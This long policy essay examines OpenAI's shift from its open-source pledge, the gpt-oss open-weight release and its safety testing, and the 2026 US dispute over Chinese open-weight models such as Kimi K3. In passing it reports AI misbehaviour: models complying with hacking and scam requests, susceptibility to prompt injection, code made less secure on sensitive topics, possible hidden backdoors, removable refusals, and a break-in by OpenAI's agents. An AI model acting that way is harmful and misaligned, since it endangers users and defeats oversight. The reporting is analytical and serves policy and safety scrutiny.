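Musk was one of those donors and gave about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He left the board in February 2018. In September 2020, after reports that Microsoft had exclusively licensed the GPT-3 model, he wrote publicly that this seemed "like the opposite of open". He sued in federal court in August 2024, arguing among other things that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which obliges the recipient to use the money for the agreed purpose.

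Musk first asked for an order to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company while the case continued. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025. There was no contract or gift document, only emails and social media posts, and she called it a "toss-up" whether they had created a trust. Several of the emails she listed concern OpenAI's non-profit status, but none of the passages she quoted from them mentions open source. The closest is from an April 2016 email in which Musk wrote that the founders had created OpenAI to keep AI's power "widely distributed", an aim that doesn't commit anyone to publishing anything.

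In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers let the claim go to trial. Musk said he had attached two terms to his gifts, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a non-profit. She cited only his own testimony as evidence of the terms, and left it to the trial to settle whether he had attached them. But she decided two points of law in his favour. A donor can sue to enforce a charitable trust in California, and a condition can count even if it only requires the charity to keep doing what it already does. Other donors may find these rulings useful, whatever the outcome of Musk's case.

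On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The judge agreed and dismissed the claims of breach of trust and unjust enrichment as untimely. So no court has decided whether OpenAI promised Musk that it would be open source, or whether it broke such a promise.

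The three-year time limit was a particular problem for the openness part of Musk's case. He had to show that he neither knew nor should have known of the wrong before August 2021. He argued that he learned the true extent of OpenAI's commercial turn only in 2023, when it announced a $10 billion deal with Microsoft. That is arguable for the company's finances, some of which were private, but the same argument is much harder to make about openness, because anyone could see in 2020 that OpenAI had not published GPT-3's weights, and Musk had complained about it.

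Openness also seems to have mattered less at the trial than money. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, repeatedly summed up the case as "You can't steal a charity". After the verdict, Molo stressed that there was no finding on the trust. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. By early December 2026, there appeared to be no public ruling on an appeal. Gonzalez Rogers had reserved several claims, including false advertising, for a second phase of the case.

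Public officials can enforce a charity's purposes too. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's restructuring and let it go ahead in October 2025. The main conditions they announced concerned safety and the non-profit's control over the new company, not the publication of its technology.

Trademark law has so far protected OpenAI's name without testing whether it is accurate. A smaller company, Open Artificial Intelligence, had registered "Open AI" and owned the domain open.ai. OpenAI sued it for infringement and won, and the court cancelled the registration. Bloomberg Law's *Owner of ‘open.ai’ Domain Appeals Trademark Suit Loss to OpenAI* (2025) reports that the smaller company appealed in August 2025. OpenAI can stop competitors from using a similar name however little it publishes, whereas the Open Source Initiative can't stop others from misusing "open source"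 because it could not get a trademark on the phrase.

### gpt-oss, an "open-weight" release

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2 in 2019. In January, soon after DeepSeek released R1, Altman had said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, though he added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it wasn't the top priority. The timing suggests that competition played a part, but Altman didn't say so in that statement.

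OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger has 117 billion parameters, uses about 5 billion of them for each token, and runs on a single data-centre chip. OpenAI also published the tokenizer, code for running the models, and a model card with test results. It withheld the training data, the training code and the base models, which are the versions it had before training them to follow instructions and reason. The model card describes the training data only as trillions of tokens of text with an emphasis on science, programming and general knowledge.

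The licence is Apache 2.0. In a separate two-sentence usage policy, OpenAI asks users to obey the law. A strict reader could object even to that, given the GNU Project's rule on export controls, but it is far less restrictive than the list of banned uses that came with Llama.

OpenAI called the models "open-weight" in its announcement, which is accurate. The name "gpt-oss" is less accurate, because programmers usually use "oss" to mean "open-source software".

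Whether gpt-oss is open source depends on who is asking:

| Test | Result for gpt-oss | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OSAID | Not open source | No training code, and far too little information about the data |
| The AI Act's licence condition | Met | Apache 2.0 allows anyone to use, change and pass on the models |
| The AI Act's exemption as a whole | Probably available | The weights and the necessary information are public, and the models seem to be below the systemic-risk threshold |

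The last row depends on training compute. OpenAI didn't publish the number of training tokens, but it did report that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. The European Commission also accepts estimates based on hardware. An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, and developers typically get perhaps 40 percent of that:

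(2.1 × 10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

Even if the chips had run at their full rated speed, the total would be about 7.5 × 10^24, still under the 10^25 at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The estimate leaves out any computing power OpenAI used to generate private training data with other models. That would also count, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed it.

Even if the exemption applies, OpenAI still owes a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. It released the models three days after these duties took effect, so it can't use the extra time that the Act gives to older models. Releasing them in the same form two years earlier would have raised the same argument about the name, but OpenAI would have had no such duties at the time.

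### What OpenAI tested before release

OpenAI postponed the release twice in the summer of 2025, the second time to run more safety tests. Altman explained that the company could not take the weights back once they were out.

The tests used the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy the company wrote for itself. The framework covers three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. In cybersecurity, it reaches that level if it removes bottlenecks to serious attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets.

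OpenAI found that the larger model, as released, was below High in all three areas. But a malicious user could modify it, so OpenAI's researchers trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity, to estimate the worst that a well-funded attacker could achieve with the company's own training methods. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group reviewed the results and concluded that neither version reached High. Both did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was also below High.

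The researchers also compared the modified model with other companies' open-weight models. They found that gpt-oss might slightly increase what such models could do in biology, but did not substantially advance the frontier.

OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method, among them the evaluator METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. For instance, it added a biology test and replaced an outdated one. This was more scrutiny than most open-weight releases get, but it was not an independent repeat of the experiment, because OpenAI chose the reviewers, ran the tests and decided which advice to take.

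The result may also not hold in later years, when people will have better training methods and tools and may get more out of the same weights than OpenAI could in 2025. OpenAI would then have no way to add protection, as it did with ChatGPT agent, a hosted product it released in July 2025. OpenAI wasn't sure that ChatGPT agent had reached High in biology, but added safeguards as if it had.

### When Meta would withhold a model

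Meta had published its own rules, the *Frontier AI Framework*, in February 2025, when it was still releasing the weights of its best models. The framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and sorts models into three levels according to how much they would help someone carry out a catastrophic attack:

- Critical: the model would "uniquely enable" such an attack. Meta would stop development, and restrict access to a small number of experts.
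- High: the model would help significantly but not enough to make the attack possible. Meta would not release it, and would limit access to a core research team while trying to reduce the risk.
- Moderate: the model would not help significantly. Meta could release it.

The word "uniquely" means that Meta could argue its model enabled nothing new if an attacker could get the same help from somebody else's. Meta's assessment could then change whenever a competitor published a stronger model, which is also the weakness of marginal risk. OpenAI's biology threshold avoids this by always comparing a model with the tools of 2021. But OpenAI's framework does allow it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High-level system without comparable protection. OpenAI promises to announce any such change publicly and not to add meaningfully to the overall risk.

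OpenAI and Meta would both withhold a model's weights because of what the model can do, and neither makes an exception for a release that meets a definition of open source. Meta's framework calls its releases "open source" and OpenAI called its own "open-weight", but the name doesn't affect either company's tests for withholding weights.

### A framework for open-weight models

In November 2026, Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, published a much more detailed set of rules for such releases. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers only general-purpose models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match the current frontier, to avoid burdening the many smaller projects.

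One definition counts a model as open-weight if the public can download its parameters, whatever else the developer publishes. It uses weights as the test for the practical reason that publishing them ends the developer's control over the model, and publishing the data as well would not restore it.

The paper wrongly describes the OSAID as treating openness as a spectrum, when the OSAID classifies an AI system only as open source or not.

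Tse and colleagues consider a release unacceptable if the combined risk from where people will use the model, who might misuse it and what it can do exceeds the harm society can withstand. They give no formula, and say developers should make an overall judgement. They also suggest that the same model might be acceptable in a society with good defences and unacceptable in another. That is sensible for a product sold country by country, but published weights reach every country at once, so a developer would have to plan for the least prepared one.

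They recommend a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones. This seems right if a developer tests the model as released, since a hosted model keeps its safeguards and a downloaded one may not. But OpenAI tested a deliberately modified version, which already accounts for part of that difference. Lowering the threshold by the full amount would count that part twice. Some extra margin would still make sense, because a release is permanent and later tools will be better.

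Before release, the framework asks developers to:

- filter dangerous material out of the training data
- test how dangerous a maliciously modified version could become
- give auditors full access to the weights
- compare the model with what people can already get elsewhere
- publish detailed documentation with the weights

The developer then assigns the model to a zone. It can publish a green model's weights in full. It should restrict or stage the release of a yellow model, for example by giving vetted researchers access first, and suspend the release of a red one. Models that exceed the best closed ones need the most testing and an outside audit, while those well below the frontier need much less.

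OpenAI's work on gpt-oss would satisfy the second and fourth requests. It would probably not satisfy the third, because the outside experts reviewed a draft and some unpublished details of the method, which is less than a full audit.

Less can be asked of developers after they release a model. They should monitor publicly hosted copies, collect reports and share warnings with other companies. Tse and colleagues want hosting sites and firms that build on the model to check users' identities and monitor use, because the original developer no longer can. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can only propose "ecosystem-level responses". They admit that monitoring after release is underdeveloped.

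They also leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse, though they say they will add it if such evidence appears. The red lines they borrow from an earlier framework do include it. The omission is questionable because, even if published models are no more likely to escape control, nobody could shut down every copy of one that did.

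Their best example of a staged release is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3, from August 2026. Security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through Z.AI's service, and the company published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. The account comes from Z.AI, but it at least shows that a company can delay publishing a model's weights and still publish them.

### What a regulator can enforce

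Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions were turning some practices into law. For the commitments described here, the position in late 2026 is roughly this:

| Commitment | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's founding aim to open source technology "when applicable" | State attorneys general and, on Gonzalez Rogers's reading, some donors |
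| The Apache 2.0 licence on gpt-oss | Anyone relying on it, in court |
| A copyright policy and training summary for gpt-oss | The EU's AI Office, since August 2026 |
| OpenAI's tests of modified versions of gpt-oss | Nobody |
| Meta's 2025 framework | Nobody when Meta published it |
| The 2026 open-weight framework | Nobody |

The licence is the firmest promise of openness in the table. Apache 2.0 grants copyright permission irrevocably, so OpenAI can't withdraw it from users who keep to the terms. But the licence covers only what OpenAI chose to publish and doesn't oblige the company to publish another model.

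California's SB 53 makes a large developer's own safety framework binding. This now applies to OpenAI and Meta, but only for models above the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. By the estimate above, gpt-oss used about a thirtieth of that. OpenAI would therefore not break SB 53 if it published another model of the same size next year without testing a modified version.

The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of models with systemic risk. Tse and colleagues attribute this duty to the EU's Code of Practice, which is voluntary. OpenAI signed the code in 2025 and Meta refused, but the Act applies to both. The Act doesn't require this evaluation for gpt-oss unless the European Commission designates it as a model with systemic risk.

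Laws against deceiving customers cover some of what remains. If a company falsely says it tested a model, the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general could take action. A company that makes no claim about testing faces much less risk under those laws.

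## The 2026 American dispute over Chinese open-weight models

Chow (2026) writes in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* that China dominated open-weight AI by the summer of 2026. American companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap and often good enough, and some officials in Washington wanted to discourage this.

The argument became public because of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. K3 is particularly good at programming and has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Meta's Muse Spark Open. Moonshot launched it on its own service on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July.

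On 20 July Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that K3 had revived plans to restrict such models. According to its anonymous sources, officials had considered four measures in 2025:

- adding Chinese AI developers to the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply
- publishing a warning about these developers from the National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office
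- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches
- using the Commerce Department's powers over supply chains against Chinese open models

Officials who feared stifling innovation had stopped all four, but some of those officials had since left. One source expected procurement rules, threats and public pressure on companies that used Chinese models, rather than an outright ban.

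A warning would need no new law and would forbid nothing, but it could have a large effect. A bank that kept using a model after the National Security Agency had warned against it would have to justify that decision if something went wrong. Companies would find a warning hard to challenge in court. A warning would be fair if the agencies published their evidence, but much less so if they only hinted at it. An article on Just Security, a national security law site, lists similar ideas, including letters from financial regulators and appearances before hostile congressional committees.

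The administration's public position was narrower. In the week of 20 July it defended open weights but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model by distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, called ordinary distillation vital to open innovation but objected to covert distillation on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies that did this.

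### The statement and the startups' appeal

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published a joint statement, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The original signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X. By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's copy of the statement (2026). OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX were among them, but Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek were not.

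The signatories argued that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without paying top prices for every task. They also argued that customers can keep their own data and avoid depending on one supplier, and that competition lowers prices. They asked the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They wanted officials to pursue unlawful copying through distillation without restricting the technique itself.

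They admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they opposed a ban, arguing that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They added that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

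Hugging Face recently put a Chinese open-weight model to this defensive use. As the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, points out, the company ran the model on its own systems to analyse a July break-in by OpenAI's agents. But attackers can download the same weights, and the signatories gave no evidence that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. The signatories also didn't say whether any model would be too dangerous to release.

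The statement never mentions China. An official could agree with all of it and still want to ban K3, as long as American companies published enough models of their own.

In a letter specifically about the Chinese models, nearly 200 startups asked Trump and other officials for "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide", HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* reports. They also wanted leading American open-weight models, and preferred targeted safeguards to broad bans. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reports their warning that a ban would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies making that prediction have a lot to lose, and it became less convincing in October, when Meta released Muse Spark Open, although switching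 models costs money and Meta's terms may not suit everyone.

### The case for restriction

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, makes the fullest case. Much of its evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. In one test, a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. CAISI also found Chinese models unusually vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. The models repeated Communist Party positions, such as denying the Tiananmen Square massacre, and newer models did so more than older ones.

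The security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek's R1 on programming tasks. When the prompt mentioned a subject the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, the likelihood of code with severe security flaws rose by as much as half, so a rate of 20% would rise to as much as 30%. The effect may have been unintended, since training a model to avoid certain subjects might disturb its other work, but the customer gets the flawed code either way. CrowdStrike also signed the July statement, so it apparently didn't think its finding justified restricting open weights in general.

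The former official accepts that running a Chinese model on American computers keeps data from flowing to China, but doing so doesn't remove these faults. Code that a startup writes with such a model may later reach a defence contractor.

Senator Cotton (2026), the Republican chair of the Intelligence Committee, made a similar point in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 29 July. Defence contractors use the coding tool Cursor, which had built a coding agent on a Kimi model. Cotton warned that Chinese models might contain backdoors and that audits offer only limited assurance. The Department of War (formerly Defense) already barred itself and its contractors from using DeepSeek. Cotton proposed extending such bans to other Chinese models and to contractors across the government, but didn't say whether a contractor could still use the models for unrelated work.

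Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a broader objection that also applies to American releases. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), he argues that open-weight models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because developers can't revoke or update them.

On 23 July CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute reported that, in early tests, K3's cyber capabilities were significantly below those of other frontier models. This weakens the case for treating K3 as an emergency, but a downloadable model can be a concern at a lower level of ability than a hosted one.

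### What the government had adopted by December

The clearest new restriction applies to DeepSeek, not Moonshot. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes a Department of Homeland Security order requiring civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Agencies can request exceptions, and the order doesn't apply to national security systems.

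The order is dated 24 July, the same day as the companies' statement, but the government did not publish it until 20 October. The shared date is probably a coincidence, since the order followed a formal review by a federal supply-chain council. The order does not affect private and personal use of DeepSeek (Udinmwen, 2026, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*).

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the U.S. government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Anthropic had meanwhile made it harder to extract its models' reasoning, partly by stopping users from editing the conversation history. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department's November rule restricts remote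 access to American chips and servers. The rule does not limit Americans' use of Chinese models.

By early December, the United States appeared to have no general ban on Chinese open-weight models, and a business could still download and run K3.

### Open-weight or open-source?

The signatories of the July statement consistently called AI models "open-weight" and kept "open-source" for software. But they began by citing the "open-source software pioneers" of the 1980s and argued that AI could repeat their success. Stallman, the best known of those pioneers, used the term "free software". The comparison also obscures the fact that weights are harder to inspect than source code.

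Journalists often changed "open-weight" to "open-source". SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) calls the models open-source throughout and attributes the security benefits to publicly available "code". This makes the signatories' argument sound stronger than it was, because the releases they were defending might include very little code. The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration* makes the same change when describing the startups' letter.

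Chinese state media also used more than one name. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) keeps the signatories' term, "open-weight". Zhang's *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, refers to "China's open-source Kimi K3 model". Chinese writers commonly use *kaiyuan*, "open source", for any model people can download, so the different names may come from translation rather than political intent.

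Moonshot was more careful. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credits the company with consistently using "open weight" in its own materials and never describing the licence as open source. The licence, which Moonshot AI published with the model, shows why. It lets people use, change, sell and pass on K3 free of charge, and bans no particular uses beyond requiring users to obey the law. But it has two conditions for larger businesses:

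- A company that sells other people direct access to language models, and whose total revenue (with its affiliates) exceeds $20 million over 12 months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.
- A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3".

Neither condition applies to purely internal use, or to people who get K3 through Moonshot or its certified partners. A cloud company with $30 million in revenue would need an agreement with Moonshot to rent out the model, but a bank with $30 billion could build it into a customer app without one. Moonshot has the same problem with cloud companies that MongoDB had in 2018, but it asks them for a contract instead of source code.

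The licence's list of covered material includes K3's weights, documentation, and code for running and training it, but not its training data. The licence also has a condition that singles out one kind of business, which breaks the 1998 Open Source Definition and would disqualify K3 from the AI Act's exemption. R1's MIT licence meets the Open Source Definition, but R1 fails the OSAID because DeepSeek is secretive about its training data.

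So "open-source" is wrong for K3 under all three tests, but defensible for R1 if only the licence counts. The Open Source Initiative replied in September that open source is better than open weights, which would apply to both models.

### How Chinese policy uses "open source"

Chinese official documents mainly treat "open source" as something to encourage. The five-year plan adopted in 2021 supported open-source communities and asked companies to publish software code and hardware designs. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 extended this to AI, calling for communities that share models, tools and datasets and encouraging universities to give students credit for contributing. These passages set no minimum for what a developer must release, so a company that publishes only weights can say it is following the policy.

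The term would matter more if a law used it. In 2024 Chinese academics published unofficial drafts of a national AI law that reduced duties or liability for free and open-source releases, much as the EU's AI Act does. Chinese safety guidance also treats open models as a source of risk, because faults in a published model can spread to products built on it.

In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. If Beijing adopted them, American startups could lose access to future Chinese releases even without an American ban.

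### Two similar models from different countries

Comparing DeepSeek's R1 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows which American measures depend only on a model's origin. Anyone can download either model under a short, permissive licence. Both companies withheld the training data, and by the earlier estimates each model took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations to train.

| Measure | R1 (China) | gpt-oss-120b (United States) |
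|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security's order (adopted) | Civilian agencies must remove it | No effect |
| Cotton's wider ban (proposed) | No government contractor could use it | No effect |
| Special liability for hosts (considered in 2025) | Hosts must guarantee its security | No effect |
| Warning from security agencies (considered in 2025) | Covered | Not covered |
| Common testing standards (proposed on Just Security) | The same tests | The same tests |
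| California's SB 53 (in force) | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |

The first four measures would treat the models differently even if they performed identically on every test. Whether that is sensible depends on the danger the measures are meant to address.

A model's origin is a reasonable guide to the danger of a deliberate backdoor. Tests may never set off a hidden trigger, so it matters who trained the model and which government can pressure them. The United States used this reasoning to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky in 2024. But Kaspersky's software had privileged access to users' computers and received regular updates from the company. Model weights stored on an American server are not updated from China, so any sabotage must have been in them from the start.

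A model's country of origin is a poor guide to its potential for misuse. R1 may refuse fewer dangerous requests than gpt-oss as released, but anyone can remove the refusals from either, so what the models can do without them matters more. Tests can measure political bias and insecure code directly, and an American model that failed them would need fixing too.

A model's origin also gets harder to define as people modify it. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or a later version hosted in Europe. If the startup had retrained the model heavily, knowing that it was originally Chinese would be less useful for predicting its behaviour, though a backdoor might survive the retraining.

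The order for federal agencies is therefore easier to justify than a national ban. Agencies hold secrets that a foreign government wants, and they lose fairly little by being cautious because they have American alternatives. A small company using R1 to sort customer complaints has much less to fear from China and may have chosen the model because it couldn't afford another.

### Interests on both sides

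Nearly everyone in the dispute had something to gain:

| Party | Stated reason | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | American leadership and competition | More models create more demand for its chips |
| Microsoft | The same | It hosts open-weight models for customers |
| The startups | Survival and innovation | Chinese models lower their costs |
| Anthropic | Developers can't recall released weights | It sells closed models that compete with K3 |
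| Cotton and the administration | Security and stopping theft | They want other countries to depend on American AI |
| Chinese state media | Openness spreads the benefits of AI | Chinese companies gain users and influence |

Some of the stated reasons serve these interests, but that doesn't show that anyone was insincere. Amodei's point about recall is true whether or not it helps Anthropic's sales.

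David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. One anonymous source told Axios that closed laboratories or their allies brought officials a new idea for banning open models every few months. The source did not name a company or produce a proposal, so the charge is a suspicion, though a reasonable one to investigate.

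A company's absence from the July statement is even weaker evidence. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing and would gain most from a crackdown. But Xinhua listed OpenAI as a signatory the next day, and Google had signed by 3 August.

Cotton's motives are clearer because he stated them. He wanted foreign customers to build on American models so that the United States could set "standards, norms, and dependencies", and he thought a ban on contractors would increase demand for American alternatives. His proposal was therefore partly industrial policy, although he may also have sincerely feared backdoors. In the Global Times article *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, Su (2026) blames American anxiety about Chinese progress, but a Chinese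 state newspaper is weak evidence of what American officials feel.

Moonshot's history suggests that it opened its models for commercial reasons. According to the newsletter Interconnected, the first Kimi model was closed and attracted little interest, so the company published the weights of later ones. With K3 it tried to keep the publicity from open weights and also earn money from the companies that host the model.

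American policy also helped Moonshot. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators complained that the administration's unpredictable treatment of American models gave customers more reason to adopt Chinese open weights. People who had downloaded a model's weights couldn't suddenly lose access to it the way Anthropic's customers had in June.

### Could the government enforce a ban?

Nobody could enforce a complete ban. Even the former State Department official who wants restrictions concedes that a ban can't recall weights people have already downloaded. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes an outright ban as nearly impossible to enforce. A company can run a model on its own servers without contacting the developer, so neither the developer nor the government would have a record of its use.

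The legal basis is also uncertain. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official cited by Interconnected, thinks courts might treat downloading open weights as an exempt transfer of "information". Export law is of little use because it mainly controls what leaves the country and exempts published material. The Entity List likewise restricts exports to a company, although Axios reported that listing Chinese developers would effectively cut off American access to their models. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, was already on the list when the American coding tools Cursor and Windsurf integrated its models.

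The government would have more power over companies that sell access to the models. The Commerce Department can block technology transactions with companies under a foreign adversary's control, which could stop American cloud firms from hosting K3. Moonshot's licence makes such a block easier, because most large hosts need a contract with the company. Interconnected points out that a host could hardly deny doing business with Moonshot after signing one, whereas a firm that only downloaded R1 under the MIT licence might have a good argument that it had done no business with the model's developer.

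K3's size makes hosts even more important. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and few people own computers that can run the model, so most would have to rent access. On the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison found seven providers offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter. A ban on hosting could therefore sharply reduce American use of K3, though it would have much less effect on the use of a small model that runs on a laptop.

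Modified copies would be harder to find. Developers often drop a model's original licence terms when they build it into software, and a supplier may not know which model is inside a tool it bought. Federal agencies already face this problem because the DeepSeek order covers other companies' products. Agencies can use contracts to require suppliers to disclose their models, but the government has no contracts with most businesses.

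A national ban would therefore mainly affect companies that obey the law and rent their models from large providers. It might protect those companies from hidden faults, and it would reduce Moonshot's American revenue. It would do very little to stop a criminal who already had the weights or could download them abroad.
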